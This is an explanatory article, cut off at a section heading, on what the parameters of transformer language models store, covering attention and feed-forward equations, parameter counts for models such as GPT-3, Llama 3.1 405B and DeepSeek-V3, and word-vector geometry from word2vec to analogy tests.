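# What the parameters of a transformer language model store: embedding tables, attention heads and feed-forward layers

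## What are the parameters of a transformer, and what is each part said to store?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. People write the code that runs it, which is short and mostly does arithmetic. The difference between a fluent model and one that produces gibberish lies almost entirely in the model's parameters, also called weights, which are a long list of numbers. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that these numbers describe the connections inside the model's neural network. A large model has billions or even trillions of parameters, and they stay fixed when people use the finished model.

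Most current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer's parameters fall into three main groups: an embedding table, with one row of numbers for each word or piece of a word; attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another; and feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. In a common reading, the table stores what words mean, the heads store relations, and the feed-forward layers store facts. But no engineer assigned these jobs to the groups, so whether the reading is right depends on what researchers find when they examine trained models.

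### From prompt to prediction

Before a transformer processes a prompt, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, so "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and whose parameters anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), goes through that model step by step.

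Each token has its own row in the embedding table. In Llama, each row is a vector of 16,384 numbers, a length called the model width, d. The model copies out the five rows for the prompt, which takes almost no computation. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) treats the table as a plain lookup table, learned along with the rest of the model. The row for "is" is the same in this prompt as in "My name is".

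Each copied row is the starting value of a running vector at its position, the residual stream. Next comes a stack of blocks (126 of them in Llama 3.1 405B), each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after the last block

final vector = embedding row + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

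This way of looking at a transformer owes a lot to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who worked at the AI company Anthropic. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. They also found that in wide models the embedding rows occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for what the layers add. (The model also rescales the vector before each layer uses it. This normalisation has few parameters, and the equations usually leave it out.)

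After the last block, the output table turns the vector at the final position, the one that began as "is", into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

*Directional Routing in Transformers* (2026) tested the prompt "The capital of France is" on an experimental transformer. The model's top prediction was "the", and "Paris" had a probability of about 0.1%. "The" is a reasonable prediction, since "The capital of France is the" is a good start to a sentence. A low rank for "Paris" is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact, and the experimenters tracked the score for "Paris" rather than whether it ranked first.

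The parameters are different from the activations, which are the numbers the model computes from them for a particular text. For this prompt, the first activations are 5 × 16,384 = 81,920 numbers, copied from five rows of a table that holds about 2.1 billion. From the first block onwards, the activations are new numbers that appear nowhere in the parameters and change with every prompt. What a model stores is in its parameters, but many experiments can only study it through the activations.

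Training begins with random parameters. The model processes a text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that actually came next. As Press points out, the training error counts every position at once, so "The capital of France is Paris" trains the model to predict "capital" after "The" as well as "Paris" after "is". If Paris gets too little probability, gradient descent adjusts the embedding table, attention heads and feed-forward layers together, with no rule about which of them should store the correction. Developers of chatbots later adjust the same parameters for other goals, such as following instructions, also without assigning roles to the parts.

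### Inside an attention head

An attention head uses four matrices of parameters. Write x_t for the residual stream at position t. At every position the head computes a query, a key and a value:

q_t = W_Q x_t,  k_t = W_K x_t,  v_t = W_V x_t

These vectors are much shorter than x_t, with 128 numbers each in Llama 3.1 405B against 16,384. To settle what position t receives, the head multiplies the query at t with the key at each position s up to and including t, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

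a(t,s) = softmax over s ≤ t of (q_t · k_s / √m)

Here m is the length of the query. Serret (2026), in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*, explains the square root: if the entries of two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m, and dividing by √m brings it back to 1. The head then mixes the values in these proportions, and its output matrix brings the mixture back to model width:

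head output at t = W_O × (sum over s ≤ t of a(t,s) v_s)

Later positions get no weight, because otherwise the model could copy the token it has to predict. The dot products don't depend on word order, so models add position information. Llama puts this information into the queries and keys, using no learned parameters.

The If Anyone Builds It supplement has a toy example with made-up numbers. Let the query at "is" be (−1, 1, −2). Suppose there are only two positions to read from: "France", with key (1, 2, −1) and value (0, 3, 1, 2), and "capital", with key (−2, 1, 1) and value (2, −2, 0, 1). (The supplement does not attach words to them.) The dot products are −1 + 2 + 2 = 3 for France and 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 for capital. Dividing by √3 gives 1.73 and 0.58, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.76 and 0.24. The mixture is

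0.76 × (0, 3, 1, 2) + 0.24 × (2, −2, 0, 1) = (0.48, 1.80, 0.76, 1.76)

which is mostly the value from "France". W_O turns these four numbers into a full-width vector, and the residual stream at "is" now contains something that came from "France".

The four matrices work in two pairs. W_Q and W_K alone determine where a head reads, and W_V and W_O alone determine what it writes, given what it read. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable. The distinction matters for the common reading because "this head stores a relation" could be a claim about either pair.

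### Inside a feed-forward layer

In its plain form, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

W_1 widens the vector, typically to about four times the model width, and W_2 narrows it again. The b's are constant offsets. The layer applies a non-linear function σ between the two matrices, which in the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero. Without σ, the two matrices would be equivalent to one, and the widening would add nothing. Each number in the widened vector is a neuron. The layer processes each position independently, using the same parameters.

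Newer models mostly use a gated version. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research into the internals of neural networks, give the example of SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020 and which Llama 3 uses:

FF(x) = W_down (swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),  where swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Each neuron now has two sets of incoming weights. One produces a number, and the other, the gate, produces a factor that multiplies it. If the gate's input is 2, the factor is about 1.76; if it is −2, the factor is about −0.24, so little of the number remains. The feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1 405B use this design to expand 16,384 numbers to 53,248 and then reduce them to 16,384 again.

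SwiGLU came out of a trial of many formulas and wasn't chosen because it seemed suited to storing facts. The paper that introduced it attributed the success of the best formulas to "divine benevolence", a line quoted in the If Anyone Builds It supplement. The idea that feed-forward layers store facts came from other work, largely by researchers who rewrote the plain feed-forward equation as a memory with keys and values.

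### The three-part reading

On this reading, the table row for "France" in the prompt stores, in effect, the fact that the word names a European country. Attention heads connect "capital" and "France" and move the result to the last position. A feed-forward layer, given a vector that represents the capital of France, adds a vector that makes "Paris" more likely.

Barez and colleagues write that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers "often" transform features and retrieve factual knowledge. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) says that many people believe in a similar division, but that what each layer does remains an open question. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) states the division more firmly, saying that knowledge is primarily in the feed-forward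 layers of the middle blocks and that attention passes it along and retrieves it.

The architecture suggests what each group of parameters might store. A row of the embedding table depends only on the token, so whatever it holds must be useful in every text where the token occurs, rather like a dictionary entry. Training can also be expected to give similar rows to words with similar meanings. In Quanta Magazine's example, "I hired a pet sitter to feed my ____", "dog" and "cat" are both likely and "chair" is not. Words that often appear in the same contexts need similar predictions, and similar rows are an efficient way to produce them.

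The intuition about heads is stronger because it rests on something close to a proof. Press notes that the attention calculation is the only part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. Elhage and colleagues show that without the blocks, the embedding and output tables can at best estimate which token tends to follow which. At the last position of the prompt, such a model would have only "is" to work from and would predict the same continuation for every text ending in "is", because information about France can reach that position only through a head.

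This establishes that heads carry information between positions, but leaves open whether they store relations. The two are easy to confuse because "relation" can mean a relation within the text or one in the world. The model has to work out afresh each time that "capital" and "France" belong together in a sentence, whereas its parameters must hold some trace of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A head could be very good at relating words within a text without storing any such facts.

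The argument that feed-forward layers store facts is partly one of elimination. They cannot move information between positions, so they must do something else, and they have ample capacity for it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives their share of the parameters as about two-thirds. Once an attention head has brought "France" to a position where "capital" is also present, a feed-forward layer can produce "Paris" from that position alone.

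Other parts of the model could store facts too. The value-output part of an attention head is also a learned map from vectors to vectors, so it could turn the vector for "France" into something like the vector for "Paris". Even the two embedding tables can hold a small fact between them. Elhage and colleagues observe that the direct route from embedding table to output table seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which no general rule of grammar would predict. The architecture allows the three-part division of labour, but the only part it enforces is that attention heads move information between positions.

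### The objection that nobody can read the numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less confident about saying what any parameter holds. In their supplement, they print the first 32 numbers of Llama's row for the word "right", which begin −0.00089, 0.01093, 0.00103, and comment that nobody currently knows what the numbers mean. Soares timed himself reading 32 numbers aloud and calculated that reading the whole row would take more than seventeen hours, after which he says he would know no more about what "right" means to Llama.

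They are right about the single numbers, but there is a better reason than how many there are. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave exactly as before, even though almost every number in the row for "right" would change. The third number in the row therefore has no meaning of its own. The rotation preserves the lengths of the rows, the angles between them, and everything the model computes from these. Quanta Magazine makes the same point when it compares embeddings to coordinates in interstellar space, which tell you only how close one known point is to another.

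Defenders of the three-part reading make claims about rows and neurons, so they do not have to explain what a single value such as 0.01093 stands for. They have to show, for example, that rows for related words point in similar directions, or that certain neurons are necessary for certain facts. Reciting a row's values is therefore a poor test of the reading, just as reading out the samples of a sound recording would not convey the tune. The objection still has some merit, because a list of the nearest neighbours of "right" falls far short of explaining what its row does over 126 layers, and it is easy to mistake the list for that explanation.

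### What would count as evidence

Geometric evidence is the easiest to collect because it requires only the parameters. If the embedding table stores meanings, the row for "dog" should be closer to the row for "cat" than to the row for "chair". If neighbouring rows mostly shared a spelling or a frequency instead, that would be evidence against this reading. Geometry can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, and correlations have the same weakness. Researchers can run thousands of texts through a model and record when a neuron is active or which tokens an attention head attends to, but a neuron that is active whenever a text mentions France may have no influence on the answer "Paris".

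Ablation, which means switching a part off to see what the model can no longer do, comes closer to showing cause and effect. On the three-part reading, a model that loses feed-forward layers should lose facts but keep much of its ability to use the prompt, and a model that loses heads should do roughly the opposite. In practice the results can be hard to interpret. The transformer in *Directional Routing in Transformers* has an extra learned mechanism, routing, that acts on the heads' output. For the France prompt, the heads without routing lowered the score for Paris by 4.94, while routing raised it by 25.57. Whether attention helps or hinders the right answer therefore depends on whether routing counts as part of attention. The separate contributions also total 16.70, while the actual score was 4.73, because of normalisation and interactions between the parts.

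Barez and colleagues raise the more general worry that an experiment may identify a real pathway but miss others that perform the same function. For example, even if a feed-forward layer does retrieve "factual knowledge about Paris", it is hard to tell whether that layer is sufficient on its own or is one of several mechanisms acting jointly.

A more ambitious test is to edit the model. Researchers change a few parameters so that the model names, for instance, Rome as the capital of France, then check whether the change carries over to other wordings and leaves other facts alone. Success is some evidence that the fact was stored where they made the change, but it isn't conclusive, because a large enough change in one layer might override a fact stored in another. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the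 behaviour.

All these tests start from a finished model, so they can show which parts that model relies on but not which other parts could have done the same job. Finding that out requires training again with a part missing or disabled. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trains models from scratch with feed-forward layers missing or enlarged. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) freezes either the feed-forward layers or the attention weights at their random starting values and trains the rest.

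With frozen queries and keys, the models still developed heads that continue repeated patterns, and they remained competitive at predicting text. This is some evidence against the view that a head's knowledge lies in its learned choice of where to read. The experimenters concluded that attention is largely responsible for reasoning from the prompt and feed-forward layers for memorising knowledge. Their account is close to the three-part reading, except that the feed-forward layers memorise together with attention.

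## How many parameters does each part have?

A few published dimensions are enough to calculate how a model's parameters are divided among its embedding tables, attention heads and feed-forward layers. The proportions have changed a lot since 2019. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, from that year, the embedding table holds almost a third of the parameters. In DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, the feed-forward layers hold 98%. These proportions show each part's capacity but not what it has learned, because engineers set them before training begins.

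### The counting formulas

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d the model width. The embedding table has V rows of d numbers, so it holds V × d parameters. A model whose output table is a separate matrix (an "untied" model) has another V × d.

In the classic design, the combined length of the queries from all the heads in a layer equals the width of the residual stream, d. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 heads with queries of 64 numbers each, and its width is 12 × 64 = 768. The heads' W_Q matrices therefore stack into one d × d matrix. The same is true of W_K, W_V and W_O, so an attention layer has 4d² parameters.

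Many newer models have fewer attention parameters because several heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads but 8 sets of keys and values, so 16 heads share each set. W_Q and W_O stay the same size, while W_K and W_V shrink to a sixteenth of their usual size. With g heads to a set, the layer has (2 + 2/g)d² parameters. The saving in parameters was secondary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, gives faster inference and smaller caches as the reasons for sharing. The cache holds the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while the model generates text.

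A classic feed-forward layer has an inner width of 4d, so its two matrices hold 8d² parameters. A gated layer has three matrices, so with inner width f it has 3df parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) sets f to 8d/3, so the gated layer also has 8d² parameters, and a whole block with unshared heads still has 12d².

A mixture of experts has E feed-forward networks (the experts) in each layer instead of one, and each expert has its own three matrices. Each layer also has a router, a small matrix with one row of d numbers per expert, which scores the experts for each token.

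| Part | Classic design | Newer designs |
|---|---|---|
| Tables, whole model | Vd (tied) | 2Vd (untied) |
| Attention, per layer | 4d² | (2 + 2/g)d² with shared keys and values |
| Feed-forward, per layer | 8d² | 3df if gated, 3dfE with E experts |

These formulas leave out biases, normalisation and learned position tables. In Llama 3.1 405B, normalisation uses 253 vectors of 16,384 numbers, or 4.1 million parameters. That is about a thousandth of one percent of the model's total, although the If Anyone Builds It supplement says that normalisation adds up to "lots and lots of parameters" over a whole model.

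### Four models counted

| Model | Layers, width | Tables | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12, 768 | 38.6M (31%) | 28.3M (23%) | 56.6M (46%) | 123.5M | 124M |
| GPT-3 | 96, 12,288 | 0.62B (0.4%) | 58.0B (33%) | 116.0B (66%) | 174.6B | 175.0B |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126, 16,384 | 4.20B (1%) | 71.9B (18%) | 329.8B (81%) | 405.8B | 405B |
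| DeepSeek-V3 | 61, 7,168 | 1.85B (0.3%) | 11.4B (1.7%) | 657.8B (98%) | 671.0B | 671B |

GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so its embedding table holds 50,257 × 768 = 38,597,376 parameters. The model is tied, so it uses the same table for output. Most of the 0.9 million parameters missing from the sum are in a second, much smaller table with one row for each of 1,024 positions in the text.

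For GPT-3, the sum is within 0.3% of the total in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing the model. The formulas are accurate enough to reveal a probable misprint in the same paper. It lists a smaller model, GPT-3 XL, with width 2,048, 24 heads of 128 numbers each and 1.3 billion parameters. But 24 × 128 is 3,072, and heads of that combined width would bring the total to 1.5 billion. With 16 heads, the combined width would be 2,048 and the total would be 1.3 billion, as listed.

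Llama 3.1 405B is untied, and each of its two tables has 128,256 × 16,384 = 2,101,346,304 parameters. (The If Anyone Builds It supplement gives 2,101,248,000, which is six rows too few.) Each attention layer has 570,425,344 parameters, which matches the formula for 16 heads to a set. Relative to its width, a Llama block is almost the same size as a GPT-3 block, with 11.875d² parameters against 12d². Meta cut attention from 4d² to 2.125d² by sharing keys and values, and increased the feed-forward part from 8d² to 9.75d² by widening the inner layer, which raised the feed-forward share of the block from two thirds to about four fifths.

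Zhang and Su (2025) counted the parameters in each matrix of DeepSeek-V3 in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*. The model width is 7,168 and the heads have a combined width of 16,384, so a single matrix for the main part of the queries would need 7,168 × 16,384 = 117 million parameters. DeepSeek instead uses one matrix to compress the residual stream to 1,536 numbers and another to expand these to 16,384, which together have 36 million parameters. Keys and values are computed in a similar way, with compression to 512 numbers. The output matrix, which does not use this compression, has 117 million of the attention layer's 187 million parameters.

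Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44 million parameters, far fewer than the attention layer. But 58 of the 61 layers have 257 experts each, which add up to 11.3 billion parameters per layer, about sixty times as many as the attention layer. The other three layers each have an ordinary gated feed-forward network with 396 million parameters.

### Why the tables shrink and the feed-forward share grows

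Tables grow in proportion to the width, while layers grow with its square, and larger models usually have more layers as well. *Predictable Scale* (2025) lists a series of models whose width grows by a factor of 2.5 from the smallest to the largest, from 1,024 to 2,560. The parameters in the tables grow by the same factor, from 134 million to 336 million, but those in the rest of the model grow almost 16 times, from 201 million to 3.2 billion. The tables' share of the parameters therefore falls from 40% to just under 10%. In the Llama 3 family, whose models all have the same vocabulary, the two tables hold 13% of the parameters in the 8B model, 3% in the 70B model and 1% in the 405B model, according to the formulas.

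L classic layers have 12Ld² parameters and two untied tables have 2Vd, so the tables are larger than all the layers together whenever L × d is less than V/6. For GPT-2's vocabulary that threshold is about 8,400, and GPT-2 small is just above it, with L × d = 12 × 768 = 9,216. Giles Thomas, a programmer who built an untied version of the model, writes in *Building intuition about LLM parameter counts* (2026) that he was surprised to find the two tables made up almost half of its 163 million parameters. Larger vocabularies raise the threshold. With 200,000 tokens, which several 2026 models have, two tables would have more parameters than all the layers of a classic model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024.

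Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. Untying GPT-2 small would add 31% to its size, whereas the second table makes up only half a percent of Llama 3.1 405B. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, traces the practice to a 2017 paper by Ofir Press and Lior Wolf, who found that it improved predictions in an older kind of network as well as saving parameters. He lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and the larger DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, says that in his experience tying almost always makes training go worse.

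Tying also makes the three-part reading harder to apply. Each row of a tied table represents a token in the input and is also used to score that token as a prediction, so describing the table as a store of word meanings is incomplete. Shravan cites a finding by Lopardo and colleagues that tied tables come to resemble the output tables of comparable untied models more closely than those models' input tables.

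Researchers disagree on whether to count the embedding tables. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an influential study of how error falls as models grow, left the embedding table out of "model size" because this made the fitted laws much cleaner. The choice makes almost no difference for GPT-3 but can matter a great deal for the small models that researchers train to fit such laws, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* warns that leaving the tables out can bias the estimates. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies a group of small models in which the tables hold between 15% and 67% of the parameters, so it reports its results without the tables, with only the output table, and with both.

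### Stored and active parameters

The middle count, which includes the output table but not the embedding table, makes sense because models use the two tables differently. For each input token, Llama 3.1 405B uses only one of the embedding table's 128,256 rows, but to predict the next token it multiplies the final vector by the whole output table.

Nearly all of Llama's other parameters take part in processing every token. The If Anyone Builds It supplement puts the work for 1,000 tokens at 810 trillion arithmetic operations, which is 2 × 405 billion × 1,000, or one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its workload is not proportional to its size. In DeepSeek-V3, the router picks the 8 best-scoring experts out of 256 for each token, and the other 248 are not used for that token. An additional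 shared expert processes every token.

Nine experts with 44 million parameters each make 396 million, exactly the size of the ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three layers. So for one token, DeepSeek-V3 uses

61 × 396M (feed-forward) + 11.4B (attention) + 0.9B (output table) + 0.1B (routers) = 36.6B

A proposed correction to DeepSeek's notes on the model's files gives the same figure, and likewise counts the output table but not the embedding table. This figure is the number of active parameters, about 5.5% of the total. Llama 3.1 405B stores fewer parameters but uses eleven times as many per token.

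The feed-forward layers in DeepSeek-V3 hold 58 times as many parameters as the attention layers, but among the active parameters the ratio is only about two to one, as in GPT-3. The stored count is relevant to how much the feed-forward layers could hold, since a fact in an idle expert is still in the model, which may use that expert for another token. The active count is a better, though still rough, guide to how much of the calculation behind a particular prediction each group does.

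The gap between stored and active parameters has widened. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or 3.7%, are active. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the router chooses 16 of 896 experts per token, or 1.8%. The active share of parameters is higher because every token also uses the attention layers, the shared experts and the output table. Most open models released in 2026 with more than 200 billion parameters use between 3% and 10% of them per token, going by the specifications Sebastian Raschka collected in *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The If Anyone Builds It supplement, written in 2025, says that newer large models try to use only a quarter or an eighth, which is now out of date for the largest open models.

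Adding experts makes a model larger while adding little computation per token. The Korean model A.X K1 had 519 billion parameters, with 192 experts per layer (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). For its successor, A.X K2, the developers raised the number of experts to 256. The total rose to 688 billion parameters, while the number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

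A model can grow by having larger experts as well as more of them. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, against 355 billion in its predecessor, GLM-4.7. The number of experts rose from 160 to 256, a factor of 1.6. The model's width also rose from 5,120 to 6,144 and the experts' inner width from 1,536 to 2,048, so by the formula 3df each expert became 1.6 times as large. The two changes therefore contributed equally, although Raschka attributes the increase mainly to the number of experts and calls the change in their dimensions slight. Extra experts leave the active parameter count almost unchanged, while larger experts raise it, which helps to explain why GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and GLM-4.7 had 32 billion.

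Published active counts are not always comparable. DeepSeek's figure includes the output table, while *KITE* (2026), a paper on expanding existing models, leaves out both tables. Active counts also cover only a single token. Different tokens go to different experts, so over a long text a model may use far more parameters than its active count. The computer still has to store all the parameters, which Zhang and Su calculate take up about 1,250 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3 at two bytes each.

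### Designs from 2026 that strain the count

Some recent models run the same layers more than once. GLM-5.4, announced in November 2026, has 78 layers. For each token, it runs the first 26 once, the next 28 twice and the last 24 once, for a total of 106 layer passes. An NVIDIA model with 4 billion parameters similarly runs 36 distinct blocks for 56 block passes in total, and another model of that size runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice.

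A single active count is not enough for such models. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 distinct layers and runs the middle twelve three times. Raschka lists it with 26.4 billion parameters in total, 3.4 billion distinct active parameters, and 5.4 billion active parameters if each is counted every time the model uses it. The total is relevant to how much the model could store, and the 5.4 billion figure to how much computation it does. Repeated layers also complicate claims that a certain kind of knowledge is in the middle of a model. A repeated layer uses the same parameters on every pass but receives different vectors, so a neuron could in principle do one job on the first pass and another on the second.

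The attention column is also harder to fill in because many 2026 models have replaced most of their attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, updates it with each new token and reads only from that summary, whereas an attention layer compares a query with the key of every earlier token. Raschka describes one version, DeltaNet, which still computes queries, keys and values, along with two gates that control the updates. The matrices that write to the summary and read from it are parameters, but the summary itself consists of activations.

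*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from the released configuration, that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers are recurrent and 24 use full attention. The recurrent layers are better included when counting attention parameters, because they also move information between positions, which no feed-forward layer can do. However, Raschka notes that recurrent DeltaNet layers retrieve specific content less precisely than full attention, which is why such models keep some full attention layers. A claim about what attention heads store may therefore apply to only about a quarter of the layers in Kimi K3.

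Some of these models also have very large tables with rows for short runs of tokens, which belong with neither the ordinary embedding table nor the feed-forward layers.

### What a large share is evidence for

Most transformers before Llama put two thirds of each block's parameters into the feed-forward layer because they copied the original 2017 transformer, which had an inner layer four times as wide as the model's width, d. Gated feed-forward layers added a third matrix, so many developers narrowed the inner layer to 8d/3 to keep the parameter count the same. The two-to-one split is therefore a convention. If the original inner layer had been only twice as wide as the model, attention and feed-forward layers would have had 4d² parameters each, and the ratio could not have been cited as a sign that the feed-forward layers hold most of what a model knows.

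Defenders of the three-part reading can reply that developers kept wide feed-forward layers, and later multiplied them, because the resulting models were good. That is some evidence that extra parameters are useful in those layers, but weaker evidence about what they are useful for. Efficiency could also explain the choice. The router lets developers add experts with little extra computation per token, so they would have reason to put new parameters in feed-forward layers even if attention layers could use them just as well.

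A part can be essential even if it holds a small share of the parameters. Attention accounts for 1.7% of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, but without it no information could pass from one position to another. The embedding table accounts for 0.14%, and without it the model would have no input.

A part's parameter count also doesn't determine how much computing it needs. The *KITE* paper warns that its per-token counts are "not measured execution costs". In an attention layer, comparing a query with the keys of earlier tokens uses no parameters beyond those that produced the vectors, but the work grows with the length of the text. In a classic model of width d, the parameters in a block need about 24d² operations per token. Comparing queries with keys and then mixing the values needs about 2nd, where n is the length of the text the model can read at once. The two are equal when n is twelve times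 the width, which for GPT-3 is about 147,000 tokens. GPT-3 could read only 2,048, so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* could reasonably ignore this computation for such models. Many 2026 models accept a million tokens. With GPT-3's design and a text of that length, the comparisons and mixing would take about seven times as much arithmetic as all the parameters in the blocks.

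## Does the embedding table hold the meanings of words?

The embedding table makes up about half a percent or less of the parameters in the three large models counted above. The three-part reading, in which this table stores the meaning of every word the model can use, is partly right. The rows of trained tables agree fairly well with people's judgements about words, and changing a row changes how the model processes the word. But a row is the same in every sentence, many words have no row of their own, and models can learn language reasonably well with tables that training never changes.

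### Why words used alike get similar rows

In the 1950s, linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that you can learn a lot about a word's meaning from the contexts it appears in, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. If you read that someone tuned an oud before a concert and later replaced one of its strings, you can guess without a definition that an oud is something like a lute.

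Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) introduced word2vec, a fast method for learning word vectors from plain text, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. Word2vec has no attention heads or feed-forward layers, and its best-known version learns two vectors for each word, e for when it is the current word and o for when it is a neighbour. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) explain in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that training aims for vectors that predict nearby words well. In practice, the algorithm takes each real pair of neighbours from the text, adds n fake pairs with randomly drawn words, and adjusts the vectors so that the dot product e · o is high for real pairs and low for fake ones.

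In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out where this training leads. Suppose words i and j are neighbours with frequency p_ij, and that they have frequencies p_i and p_j on their own. The pair then turns up as a real pair in proportion to p_ij and as a fake one in proportion to n p_i p_j. The model treats the dot product as the log of the odds that a pair is real, so the best value is

e_i · o_j = log( p_ij / (p_i p_j) ) − log n

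The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. If "dog" and "barked" are neighbours 100 times as often as they would be by chance, their PMI is log 100 = 4.6. With five fake pairs for each real one, their dot product should be 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0. Word2vec therefore approximately factorises a large table of co-occurrence statistics into two smaller tables of vectors, although nobody programmed it to compute the large table.

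This explains why words used in similar ways have vectors that are close together. If "dog" and "cat" have similar PMI with every neighbour, their vectors need similar dot products with every o, and the simplest solution is for the two vectors to be similar. A limit of the method is that "hot" and "cold" also have close vectors, despite being opposites, because they appear in many of the same contexts.

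Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words, as *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out. Real word vectors are much shorter and can only approximate the full table. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), they keep the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence statistics, or more precisely the top eigenvectors of a matrix close to the PMI matrix. Longer vectors add finer patterns. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) compares these statistics with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. It finds that average co-occurrence falls quickly as the distance between two words in the tree grows, so the vectors partly reflect the tree even though the algorithm uses only text.

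The same reasoning seems to apply to language models, although they predict the next token rather than a random neighbour. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model that learns one vector for each context and one for each word, and finds that concepts emerge as the main components of the training statistics. In a transformer, the word vectors that multiply a context vector are the rows of the output table, so this result applies most directly to that table, or to a tied one. An untied input table is trained more indirectly, through all the layers above it.

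### King minus man plus woman

The most famous evidence that word vectors hold meanings is an analogy. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues reported that if you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the closest word vector to the result is "queen". Small made-up vectors show how this could work. Let the first number stand for royalty and the second for gender:

man = (0, 1),  woman = (0, −1),  king = (3, 1),  queen = (3, −1)

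king − man + woman = (3, 1 − 1 − 1) = (3, −1) = queen

Real vectors don't match so exactly. Writers also use "queen" for bees and rock bands, among other things. We can represent these other uses by adding a third number to every vector, 2.5 for "queen" and 0 for the other three words. The calculation now gives (3, −1, 0). Its cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way) is 0.78 with "queen" and 0.80 with "king", so the closest word to "king minus man plus woman" is "king".

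The standard test avoids this result by excluding the three input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, questioned whether success on such a test is evidence of consistent differences between vectors, and compared the vector arithmetic with simpler methods that don't use the difference. One such method picks the nearest neighbour of "king". In the example above that is also "queen", so subtracting "man" and adding "woman" did not change the answer. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) confirms that without the exclusion the answer is usually one of the input words, most often the one in the place of "king". It attributes this to the differences between word pairs, which are not similar enough for the arithmetic to work. According to *Sentence Analogies* (2020), the exclusion "drastically improves" scores.

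The objection weakens the headline result, but it doesn't show that the regularity is imaginary. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) proposes that each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, that determine how often it occurs with other words. If each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio by its own factor, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per attribute, so "king" differs from "man" by the same amount as "queen" from "woman". The paper notes that the pattern survives when researchers delete from the text every pairing of the words in the analogy, such as "king" with "queen", so it must come from how people use the four words with all the others.

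One early example involves facts as well as word meanings. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" gives "Paris". The same caution about excluded answers applies, but the result suggests that a table of word vectors can hold some information about which city is the capital of which country, without any feed-forward layer.

### Directions in the tables of current language models

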